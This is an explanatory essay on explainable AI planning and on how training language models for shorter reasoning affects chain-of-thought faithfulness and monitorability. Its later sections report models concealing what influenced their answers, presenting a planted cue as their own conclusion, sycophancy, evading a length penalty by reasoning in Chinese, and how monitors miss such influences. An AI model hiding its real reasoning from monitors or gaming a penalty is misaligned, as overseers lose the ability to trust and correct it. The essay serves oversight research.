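A delivery robot or a software agent chooses among separate actions, so its planner can't bend a path by a few degrees. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström extend the idea to problems written in PDDL, the standard language for planning tasks. Their program uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. It converts each plan into what the observer would see and estimates, after every step, how strongly the actions so far point to the true goal rather than three others. For each goal, it divides the lowest cost of any plan for that goal by the lowest cost of any plan for it that includes the observed actions. A ratio near one means the actions make sense for that goal. The program then scores each plan by its average legibility minus γ times its length, and picks the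 plan with the highest score.

Persiani and Hellström ran the program on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each. The table gives results for six of the domains when the observer sees every action. Each figure is a multiple of the corresponding figure for the lowest-cost plan.

| Domain | Legibility, no length penalty | Length, no length penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
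|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics (package delivery) | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world (stacking blocks) | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making plans more legible is worthwhile in logistics with a small length penalty, where plans 17% longer score 43% higher. In the grid domain, plans 22% longer score no higher. Without a penalty, some plans in logistics and blocks world repeat loops of actions that keep raising the score, and with γ = 0.1 the program returns nearly the shortest plan in every domain. Generating 200 candidates instead of 50 without a length penalty raised average legibility from 1.31 to 1.54 times that of the shortest plan, but also raised average length from 1.36 to 2.09 times. A developer would therefore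 have to measure how much legibility improves with added length for each kind of task. The observer in these tests was a program, and the scores have yet to be checked against what people can infer.

### Doing what the observer expects

Legible actions help an observer who doesn't know the goal. The manager who asked for a storage clean-up knows the goal but may still find the agent's actions strange because the agent knows different facts. Planning researchers call each party's picture of the task its model. A model includes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. For each action, it also includes what the action requires, what it changes and how much it counts against a plan.

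An explicable plan is close to what the observer would expect, given the observer's model. The plan must work in the robot's model, and its cost in the observer's model must be close to the lowest possible there. Its cost in the robot's own model may be much higher than necessary.

Sometimes no safe plan matches what an observer expects, so the AI has to explain the plan it uses. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over if it doesn't tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this expects Fetch to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down. Fetch has to add a step that tucks in its arm and also lowers its torso.

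### Correcting the observer's picture

Chakraborti and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the observer's model, a process they call model reconciliation. In the Fetch example, the person needs only one correction, which is that the robot must tuck its arm to drive. Once the person accepts this, they can see that the robot's plan is the shortest available, and it no longer looks odd.

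The robot could list every difference between the two models without any search, but most of the list may have nothing to do with the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of corrections to the observer's model after which no other plan looks easier. If the corrections only made the robot's plan look possible, the observer could still wonder why the robot didn't do something easier.

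Such a short explanation can fail when the person learns more. If they also learn that Fetch must crouch before driving, but don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, they will expect separate tuck and crouch actions, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation avoids this by stating that driving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. No further true correction can then make another plan look better.

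The program searches for the shortest explanation by starting from the observer's model and trying each correction on its own. It runs an ordinary planner on each corrected model to find an optimal plan. If the robot's plan is equally good in that model, the search ends and the corrections in it are the explanation. If no single correction is enough, the program tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on. It saves some time by first trying corrections that concern the actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the observer would expect.

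With n differences there are 2ⁿ possible models, which makes 1,024 for ten differences, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one it tries. Search times for four block-stacking problems rose steeply:

| Differences between the models | Quickest problem (seconds) | Slowest problem (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 110 |
| 7 | 7.3 | 607 |
| 10 | 48 | 6,850 |

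The slowest search took almost two hours. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the full planning step with quicker checks. On two package-delivery problems, this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but the program returned three corrections when the observer needed at least five, so the plan would still have looked worse than some alternative.

The computing time makes the explanation shorter. On planetary rover problems with ten differences, the program took 13 to 105 seconds to find explanations of only one or two corrections. If a person needs ten seconds to read each correction, leaving out eight saves 80 seconds of their time, which costs far more than 105 seconds of a computer's. But the robot can't act until the search finishes, so when the search takes two hours, it would do better to list all ten differences.

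### How people used the corrections

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people, using maps of a damaged building. In the first part, 22 participants played the robot and marked corrections on a colleague's outdated map to justify a route. Participants given no instruction about length mostly marked every difference. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly produced the same kind of minimal explanation as the program. People seem to see brevity as a response to limited time or bandwidth, not as part of a good explanation.

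Some participants kept their explanations short by leaving out whatever the robot's movements would reveal. If the robot drives down a corridor that the map shows as blocked, anyone watching can work out that the corridor is clear. An explanation given before the action can't rely on this and may have to be longer.

In the second part, 27 other participants played the commander. They saw a route on an outdated map and had to judge whether it was the best route or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged correctly. They could also tell when an incomplete explanation showed only that a route was workable. Most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot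 had grown.

None of the routes was impossible, although participants were told they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible one. The robot's corrections to the map were always true. The study therefore shows that people can draw the right conclusion from correct information, but not that they can catch a robot's mistake. Someone deciding whether to approve a deletion reads the explanation mainly to catch mistakes, and greater trust could make that harder.

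### Trading corrections against efficiency

A planner doesn't have to choose between explaining everything and doing exactly what people expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe an algorithm called MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), which selects a plan and its explanation together. The plan has to work in the robot's model, and it has to look like the best one to an observer who has accepted the corrections. Among the pairs that qualify, MEGA picks the one with the lowest score:

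score = number of corrections + α × (plan cost − lowest possible plan cost)

The weight α is the maximum number of corrections the robot should give to save one unit of plan cost. When α is zero, MEGA picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections, however inefficient. When α is large, it picks the most efficient plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it.

Suppose the manager believes that the company's website still uses the old customer database and that no tested backup exists. In fact the website has moved to a new database, a backup ran last night, and that backup has passed a test. The agent has three options:

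- Efficient plan: delete the database immediately. This needs all 3 corrections.
- Middle plan: make and test a new backup, then delete the database. This takes 2 minutes longer and needs 1 correction, that the website has moved.
- Expected plan: also switch the website to the new database, although it has already moved. This takes 6 minutes longer than the efficient plan and needs no corrections.

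The scores are 3 for the efficient plan, 1 + 2α for the middle plan and 6α for the expected plan.

| α | Efficient plan | Middle plan | Expected plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Expected |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Middle |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Efficient |

The expected plan is best when α is below 0.25, because 6α is then less than 1 + 2α. The middle plan is best when α is between 0.25 and 1, where 1 + 2α is less than the efficient plan's 3. When α is above 1, the agent should follow the efficient plan, deleting the database immediately and giving all three corrections.

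These thresholds follow from the time it takes to avoid each correction. The new backup avoids two corrections with 2 minutes of work, or 1 minute each. Avoiding the remaining correction takes another 4 minutes. A middle plan is worth having only because some corrections take less time to avoid than others. If the new backup took 5 minutes and the expected plan still took 6, the middle plan would not be the best choice at any α.

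An operator can set α by comparing the value of people's time with the value of the agent's. Suppose a correction takes half a minute to read. If the manager's time is worth the same as the agent's, one extra minute of the agent's work is equivalent to two corrections, so α is 2 and the agent should explain. If the manager's time is worth ten times as much, each correction is equivalent to five minutes of the agent's work, so α is 0.2 and the agent should do what the manager expects.

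Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a rescue robot whose commander has an outdated map. The robot's best route uses two openings that appeared when walls collapsed, and justifying it takes three corrections to the map. A route closer to the commander's expectations takes only one correction, that rubble has blocked a passage, but the robot has to clear other rubble on its way. Every route needs some explanation, because the one the commander expects is impassable.

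In the study with commanders, the efficient routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Middle routes averaged a cost of 8.5 with one correction, and expected routes averaged 16 with none. Going from 2.5 corrections to one added 3 to the average cost, and going from one to none added 7.5. These differences suggest that eliminating the last correction can add much more to a route's cost than shortening the explanation does, although the averages come from different sets of maps.

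Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. That was less often than for other routes, but MEGA's score would have assigned no penalty in these cases. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed the requests to caution, which the scoring rules encouraged, and to the difficulty of working out the best route by eye. Participants also split into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, so a single α would suit neither well.

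The score also treats all corrections as equal. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* notes that a plan can have several minimal explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. A manager may immediately accept that a backup ran last night but want evidence that the website has moved.

MEGA has to search through possible models, as the program that finds minimal explanations does. On six test problems, the search took between 1 and 45 seconds with two model differences, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes with ten. But one search is enough for every value of α, because the algorithm can keep the candidates and recalculate their scores. An operator who searches in advance can then change α with almost no extra computation.

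### Paying once instead of every time

If the agent deletes databases every week, it will repeat the same corrections to the manager or the same unnecessary steps each time. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) considers changing the environment so that the efficient plan is also the one people expect.

Their example is a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect the robot to go between the tables, but it can't fit and has to go around. Two barriers would show that the gap is closed, so the longer route would look normal. A program chooses among possible changes by adding up the cost of installing them, the cost of the robot's plans and a penalty for surprising people. Installing barriers was expensive in this example, so the program recommended none for a single delivery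 but both for ten deliveries.

Surprise also wears off. Kulkarni and colleagues assume a 10% chance at each repetition that people stop minding, so ten deliveries incur about 6.5 times the surprise penalty of one, and the total can never exceed ten times. But the robot has to do any extra work every time. In a truck-delivery domain where the changes made the plans longer, the program recommended changes for short series of tasks but none for 50 repetitions, because by then the extra work would have outweighed the surprise it prevented.

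In simulations, the changes cut the surprise score by 85% in a block-stacking domain while making plans 10% longer, and by 59% in a grid domain without making plans longer. These percentages are less precise than they look because the score grows exponentially with the difference between the expected and actual plans, so a few very strange plans dominate the averages. The searches in both domains also hit a 30-minute limit, at which point the program returned the best change it had found.

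Many of the changes involve telling people about a rule once. In the grid domain, for instance, people expect the robot to move diagonally, and the change might be a notice that it can't do so in certain places. A company could similarly announce that its agents delete databases only after the website has moved and a backup has passed a test. If writing and introducing this rule takes ten hours of work and saves the agent 6 minutes per deletion, that time is recovered after 100 deletions. If following the rule adds 2 minutes to each deletion, the saving falls to 4 minutes and recovering the time takes 150 deletions. Both figures treat an hour of staff time as equal to an hour of the agent's time, so the real number would usually be higher.

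### Where the savings could disappear

A short explanation is safe only if the planner knows what the observer believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the observer's model in the same format as its own, and that the observer is as good as the robot at finding the best plan. If the agent wrongly assumes that the manager knows about last night's backup, it will leave out the correction the manager needs. This could easily happen, as the five people with five different expectations of HERB show. An agent that is unsure what the observer knows should give more corrections than the formula gives, which reduces the saving.

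The observer can also resolve this uncertainty by asking questions. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a user questions a plan by proposing a constraint to add. For example, the manager might ask why the agent doesn't make a new backup first. The planner then solves the problem with that step included, and the manager can compare the two plans. The agent doesn't have to guess the manager's objection, but every question requires another planning run and more of the manager's time.

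The explanations must also be honest. The 2017 method allows only corrections that agree with the robot's model, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule a planner could give explanations that are false according to that model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how the same models of people's beliefs can be used to deceive and lie. A formula that rewards short explanations and efficient plans would score a lie higher whenever one false statement could replace three true ones. MEGA's score would not prevent this, so the rule about which corrections the planner may use has to.

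An honest correction can still be wrong, because it reports only what the agent believes. If the website still uses the old database, the efficient plan takes the website offline. Telling the manager that the website has moved gives someone who knows better a chance to object. The expected plan offers a different protection, because switching the website and making a new backup would be the right steps if the manager's model were correct. MEGA treats the agent's model as correct, so it counts these steps as pure waste. An operator who doubts the agent's model should set a lower α, or add the expected cost of a mistake to the cost of each plan.

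The tests also used small, tidy problems with at most about ten differences between the models. Twenty differences would allow more than a million possible models, and a company's staff and its agent may disagree about far more than twenty facts. A language-model agent also has no explicit list of what each action requires, changes and costs, so the algorithms don't have two lists to compare. The agent can write a sentence about the backup, but these algorithms can't guarantee that the sentence is the shortest sufficient explanation, or even that it is true.

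## How the length of written reasoning affects what a monitor can see

Researchers can measure how much information a monitor gets from an agent's written reasons, and whether it gets less when the model writes less, although nobody can guarantee that those reasons are true. Developers want shorter reasoning because models often write much more than a problem needs, as the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) describes. If training for brevity removes words that a monitor relies on, it saves compute but weakens oversight.

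### How to score monitorability

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong deletions. A monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Another monitor catches 8 of the 10 wrong deletions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless actions, or about 50. It is only about 95% accurate, but it is the only useful monitor of the two because the first catches no wrong deletions.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI devised a score that later studies have adopted because it avoids this problem. It multiplies the true positive rate (the share of bad cases that the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone):

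score = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

A monitor that never flags anything scores 0 × 1 = 0, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The score also does not depend on how common bad cases are.

Both rates are harder to measure when the monitor has to detect what influenced an answer. Experimenters typically add a cue to a question, such as a remark that most colleagues favour answer D, and measure how much more often the model answers D. But in some of the runs where the model answers D with the cue, it would have done so without it, and nobody can tell which runs those are.

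In an invented example, the model answers D in 20% of runs without the cue and in 50% with it. The cue therefore accounts for at least 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the D answers. If the monitor flags 48% of the D answers, its true positive rate is 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80. There are two true negative rates, one for runs without the cue and one for runs in which the model saw the cue but chose another answer. If they are 0.97 and 0.93, the square root of their product is 0.95, and the score is again 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

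An operator may care much more about one kind of error than the other. If an agent takes a million actions a day and 100 are wrong deletions, this monitor catches 80 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms. At $5 per human review, those false alarms cost $250,000 a day. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise the score from 0.76 to 0.79 and save $200,000 a day. Raising the true positive rate from 0.80 to 0.834 would improve the score just as much but catch only about three more wrong deletions a day. An operator should therefore ask for both rates as well as their product.

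False alarms are common. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, tested an inexpensive monitor on models that had received misleading cues. For Qwen3-14B, they estimated that in 2.3% of cases a cue changed the answer and the monitor did not flag it. In 54.7% of cases, the monitor raised a flag although the model had kept its original answer.

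### Three ways to train for brevity

Developers usually shorten reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. In the formulas below, *correct* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of tokens in the attempt.

A method called ThinkPrune sets a hard limit of L tokens. It cuts off every attempt at that point and rewards only what remains:

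reward = correct(first L tokens)

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer gets the same reward after 3,900 tokens as after 500, so the model isn't rewarded for shortening reasoning that already fits.

L1 puts a target length in the prompt, such as an instruction to think for 1,000 tokens, and penalises the model for missing it in either direction:

reward = correct − α × |target − n|

If α is 0.0002, for example, missing the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.2 points. The target varies from problem to problem during training, so users can later choose a length.

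A group length penalty has no fixed limit or target. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's reward depends on how its length compares with that of its siblings:

λ = 0.5 − (n − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

A right answer earns 1 + β × λ. A wrong answer earns β × λ if λ is negative and nothing otherwise, so the model never gains by being wrong quickly. With β set to 1, four attempts might earn these rewards:

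| Tokens | Answer | λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Right | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 600 | Wrong | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Right | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | Wrong | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Unlike a hard limit, this penalty keeps pushing. However short the attempts become, the shortest right answer still earns more than a longer one.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a similar comparison:

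reward = correct × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt is longer than the average correct attempt at that problem, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Since α is below 1, even a long correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. After only 100 training steps, a model with 7 billion parameters used 65% fewer tokens on school mathematics and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. On competition problems, where fewer of its tokens were unnecessary, it used 16% fewer and lost 3.3 points.

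Arora and Zanette also proved that, in a simplified setting, the best possible model under this reward gives the shortest correct response to every question. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so researchers have to measure how much useful text training removes.

The method used to shorten reasoning can matter as much as the amount removed. *ORION* (2025) argues that penalties tied to a token budget, such as L1's, often make models think too little about hard problems and too much about easy ones. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues) warns that naive length penalties can destabilise training. *ORION* saves tokens partly by teaching a model to reason in a compact symbolic language, which a person might not be able to follow even if no step is missing.

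### Faithfulness after shortening

The most thorough comparison so far is *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, which Samuel Lewis-Lim and colleagues published in October 2026. They applied ThinkPrune, L1 and the group length penalty to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained the models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, and the models then wrote less on other subjects too. They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings for each model and 15 in all.

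To measure faithfulness, they used seven tasks that call for a prediction or decision, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. The predictors were three other language models, which worked from a model's answer about one person to its answer about a similar one, first without its reasoning and then with it. The faithfulness score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning delivers:

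faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Before shortening, Olmo3-7B's reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. That is 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, a score of 38%.

| Training for brevity | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Hard limit | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group length penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
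| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but some models wrote much less without becoming less faithful. The hard limit shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and left its faithfulness score almost unchanged. The group length penalty shortened it by 65%, and the score rose. The same penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 75% and lowered its score by almost ten points.

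Missing text can't be the main explanation, because models that wrote more were often no more faithful. Qwen3-8B scored lower with a target of 3,000 tokens than with a target of 512. With the 3,000-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote nearly three times as much as Qwen3-8B did under the group length penalty, but its score fell 18 points while Qwen3-8B's rose three.

### Why the models became harder to predict

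If a model answers the same question differently each time, even a perfect explanation of one answer won't let a predictor reliably guess the next. When a model answers yes in 60% of runs, a predictor can do no better than always guessing yes, which is right 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times and calculated the highest score a predictor could reach, which comes from always guessing the most common answer.

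Training Olmo3-7B to shorten its reasoning, with a 3,000-token target, lowered this ceiling from 73% to 47%. In 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, the falling ceiling accounts for more than half of the drop. Across all 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length.

On the diabetes task, for example, before training to shorten its reasoning, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, about half of runs for those in the prediabetic range, and a quarter of runs for those with normal glucose. It still named glucose, but its answers no longer reliably matched the patient's glucose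 range. Its faithfulness score dropped from 77% to 12%.

Shortening the reasoning made some models more consistent on some tasks. On predicting whether bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 75% to about 84% and its faithfulness score by around 20 points.

Shortening did make the reasoning itself worse in one respect. When the second person's details changed the model's answer, reading the reasoning about the first person lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points even before shortening. After shortening, their accuracy fell another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. Readers most need help in these cases, because the explanation has to show which detail would change the decision.

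How much inconsistency matters depends on what the operator is deciding. Before letting an agent delete databases unsupervised, they need to know what it will do next time, so an agent that gives the same reasons but acts differently is a poor candidate. A reviewer approving a single deletion only needs to know what drove that decision. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) likewise argues that monitoring can work without completely faithful reasoning, as long as a monitor can see what the model used the reasoning to think about.

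### Which influences the monitor still detected

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested monitorability with two sets of cues. One set revealed the user's opinions, either in a short profile or through material such as emails. A model is sycophantic if it shifts its answer to match those opinions. On this test, no model made to reason more briefly scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some wrote 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning typically began by summarising the user's profile and then related the answer to it. Admitting such an influence may take only one sentence, which can fit in a short text.

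The other cues, which appeared in 150 medical exam questions, presented a wrong answer as the majority view of colleagues or the most frequent diagnosis. Most shortened models lost 0.1 or less on this test. But with the 512-token target, all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The models concealed the cue in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning it. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before shortening. In one case, about a patient who developed a high fever and rigid muscles after surgery, the cue named the wrong drug. Both versions of the model chose that drug, but the original gave the cue as its reason, while the version with shortened reasoning gave a clinical argument. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had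 reached on its own. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

The number of tokens a model wrote was a poor predictor of whether it would fail. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under a hard limit, yet it scored 0.49 against 0.83. The drop in score depended more on how much shorter the reasoning was than before training, with a correlation of 0.68. Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't establish why, but a model that normally needs 2,000 tokens may have to leave out real steps to fit into 600, while one that normally uses 800 may only have to drop repetition.

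The settings that did most harm to monitoring also did obvious harm to the models' work, as their results on mathematics problems show:

| Training for brevity | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,406 | 92% | 5,497 | 89% |
| Hard limit | 1,781 | 91% | 1,061 | 93% |
| Group length penalty | 855 | 91% | 893 | 90% |
| Target of 512 tokens | 347 | 68% | 436 | 69% |

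Developers running ordinary performance tests would reject the 512-token target because it lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. Those tests would not reveal the group length penalty's effect on Qwen3-4B, which became much harder to predict but kept its accuracy in mathematics. Some models with shortened reasoning also became easier to mislead. Under the group length penalty, the remark about the most frequent diagnosis swayed Olmo3-7B's answers in 39% of cases instead of 25%.

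These results all come from small models answering single questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test longer tasks in which an agent pursues a hidden goal, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably enough. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a monitor would catch an agent with shortened reasoning during a long clean-up.

### Why earlier studies disagree

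Earlier experiments on length penalties had mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that such penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks that penalized reasoning beyond a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words, although some of their models learned to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because words were counted by the spaces between them and Chinese has none.

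Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as disclosure. Arora and Zanette searched their trained models' reasoning for words from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor", and concluded that their length penalty reduced faithfulness. Luc Feron and a co-author re-examined the same models in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of experiments from early 2026. They counted a response as faithful only if the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer depended on the hint. By this measure, the models became more faithful as the penalty increased.

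The two measures differ when a model writes that the professor favours an answer but that it must think for itself, and then gives the professor's answer anyway. A word search counts this as disclosure, although the sentence denies the influence. Longer reasoning has more room for such remarks. The rates also changed considerably when the hint moved from the start of the prompt to the middle or end, so a small difference between studies may not be due to length.

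Feron and the co-author found the same improvement in two models that they trained. Short responses were already more faithful before training, but a shift towards short responses explained at most 41% of the improvement. They did not identify what caused the rest. The models also took more shortcuts after they were trained to write shorter responses. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the original Qwen3-4B checked it word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time, and half of its errors came from checking whole paragraphs at once. A reviewer could see this shortcut in the reasoning.

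Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They compared eight ways of making Qwen3-4B write less or more, including skipping the thinking stage and asking the model to refine its own answer. With methods that produced longer output, the model mentioned misleading cues more often (a correlation of 0.63) and less often followed them without saying so (−0.63). Eight methods are a small sample for a correlation, and they differ in much more than length. Reviewing its answer gives the model a second chance to notice the cue, so the review may matter more than the extra tokens.

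Allowing longer responses during training may not help either. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and changed only the maximum response length. Its average monitorability score was 0.36 with a maximum of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, even though the longer limits slightly improved its performance. They suggest that the longer limits encouraged rambling reasoning that is harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues instead varied how long models could think when in use, so thinking for longer on a particular question may help a monitor even if training with a longer limit does not.

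### When the model has to write

A model's need to write out its reasoning is often a better argument for monitoring than the length of the text. If it can't reach an answer without written reasoning, the text can't just be a justification invented afterwards. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that the known failures of monitoring came from tasks where models didn't need to write out their reasoning, and that reasoning becomes monitorable when they do.

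Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this isn't always enough. They distinguish four levels of need. Suppose a monitor wants to know whether the word "old" in a database's name influenced an agent's decision to delete it:

- Level 0: the agent could have decided without writing anything.
- Level 1: the agent has to write to work out which services use the database, but the name can still tip the decision separately at the end.
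- Level 2: the name affects the written work itself, for example by making the agent check fewer services.
- Level 3: the agent has to spend several steps in a row reasoning mainly about the name, perhaps to decode the company's naming system.

The researchers tested Level 1 with difficult classification tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. Then they removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of the case. If the model is right in 50% of runs with a fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the right answers.

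By this calculation, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. A language model labelled the responses, and the researchers agreed with its labels when they checked by hand samples of those that seemed to leave a factor out.

To test for Level 2, they took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and cut it off where the model settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the prompt, left the reasoning unchanged, and measured how far the answer shifted. The shift was only about 7% of the fact's full effect for the patient's sex, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. The facts therefore affected the answer mostly by changing the written reasoning, even though that reasoning did not give them as reasons. Longer reasoning of the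 same kind would not necessarily reveal them.

Bürger and colleagues think that Emmons and colleagues probably tested Level 3, where monitoring worked almost perfectly. They expect reasoning at that level to be monitorable if enough consecutive steps concern the influence, but this remains a hypothesis. Their own tests used harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters. They report only a version of the true positive rate because their method can't establish when a fact had no influence.

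Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, explain in general terms why reasoning can matter to the action and still be useless to a monitor. They write I(A; B | C) for the amount that B reveals about A to someone who already knows C, and split what the reasoning reveals about an action into two parts:

I(action; reasoning | prompt) = I(property; reasoning | prompt) + I(action; reasoning | property, prompt)

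The property is what the monitor is checking, such as whether a deletion breaks a record-keeping rule. Only the first part on the right helps with that. If the agent writes 2,000 tokens about which command to use and in what order to delete the tables, a reader can predict its action in detail without learning anything more about whether it breaks the rule. Reasoning can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × the first part), so if the first part is zero, reading the reasoning can't make any monitor more accurate.

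### A smaller model that thinks for longer

An operator can also choose a smaller model that thinks for longer, which can be easier to monitor but needs more compute. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". A smaller model can do less computation between one token and the next, so it has to write down more of its intermediate results. OpenAI has also found that models are less able to control the form of their reasoning when they think for longer, and that larger models are more able to control it. These findings suggest that a smaller model that thinks for longer would be less able to disguise its reasoning.

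As a made-up example, suppose a large model uses 1,000 tokens for a decision at $50 per million tokens, and a small model needs 6,000 tokens at $10 per million. Both models write 100 tokens a second, and a monitor costs $8 per million tokens it reads.

| | Large model, brief | Small model, lengthy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5 cents | 6 cents |
| Monitor's reading | 0.8 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Total | 5.8 cents | 10.8 cents |
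| Writing time | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |

The small model's writing costs only a fifth more, but the total nearly doubles because the monitor has six times as much to read. For a million decisions a day, the difference is $50,000. The extra 50 seconds may be a bigger obstacle if someone is waiting for the result.

Training the small model to that level also takes compute. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that it takes far more than training a larger model of the same ability, because reinforcement learning improves models much less efficiently than the initial training on text. Some operations, such as recalling a fact, also take much less compute inside the network than when written out in steps.

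Its proposed alternative keeps the larger network but trains it to stop early on easy tokens, which leaves less spare computation for hidden planning. In a trial with 50 school mathematics problems, a moderate setting skipped 6.4% of the network's layers and lowered a judge's rating of the text's coherence from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. The most aggressive setting skipped 22.4% and lowered the rating to 1.1. The trial did not test whether the model wrote down more of its real reasoning, which is the purpose of the design.

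### What extra tokens buy

Longer reasoning costs more but does not reliably improve understanding. Under the group length penalty, Qwen3-8B used about 350 tokens for each prediction instead of about 1,000. At $15 per million tokens and 100 tokens a second, that saves about 1 cent and 6.5 seconds per prediction, or nearly $10,000 a day at a million predictions a day. The longer reasoning was also slightly less useful to a predictor. With Qwen3-4B, however, keeping the longer reasoning would have avoided a large loss of faithfulness.

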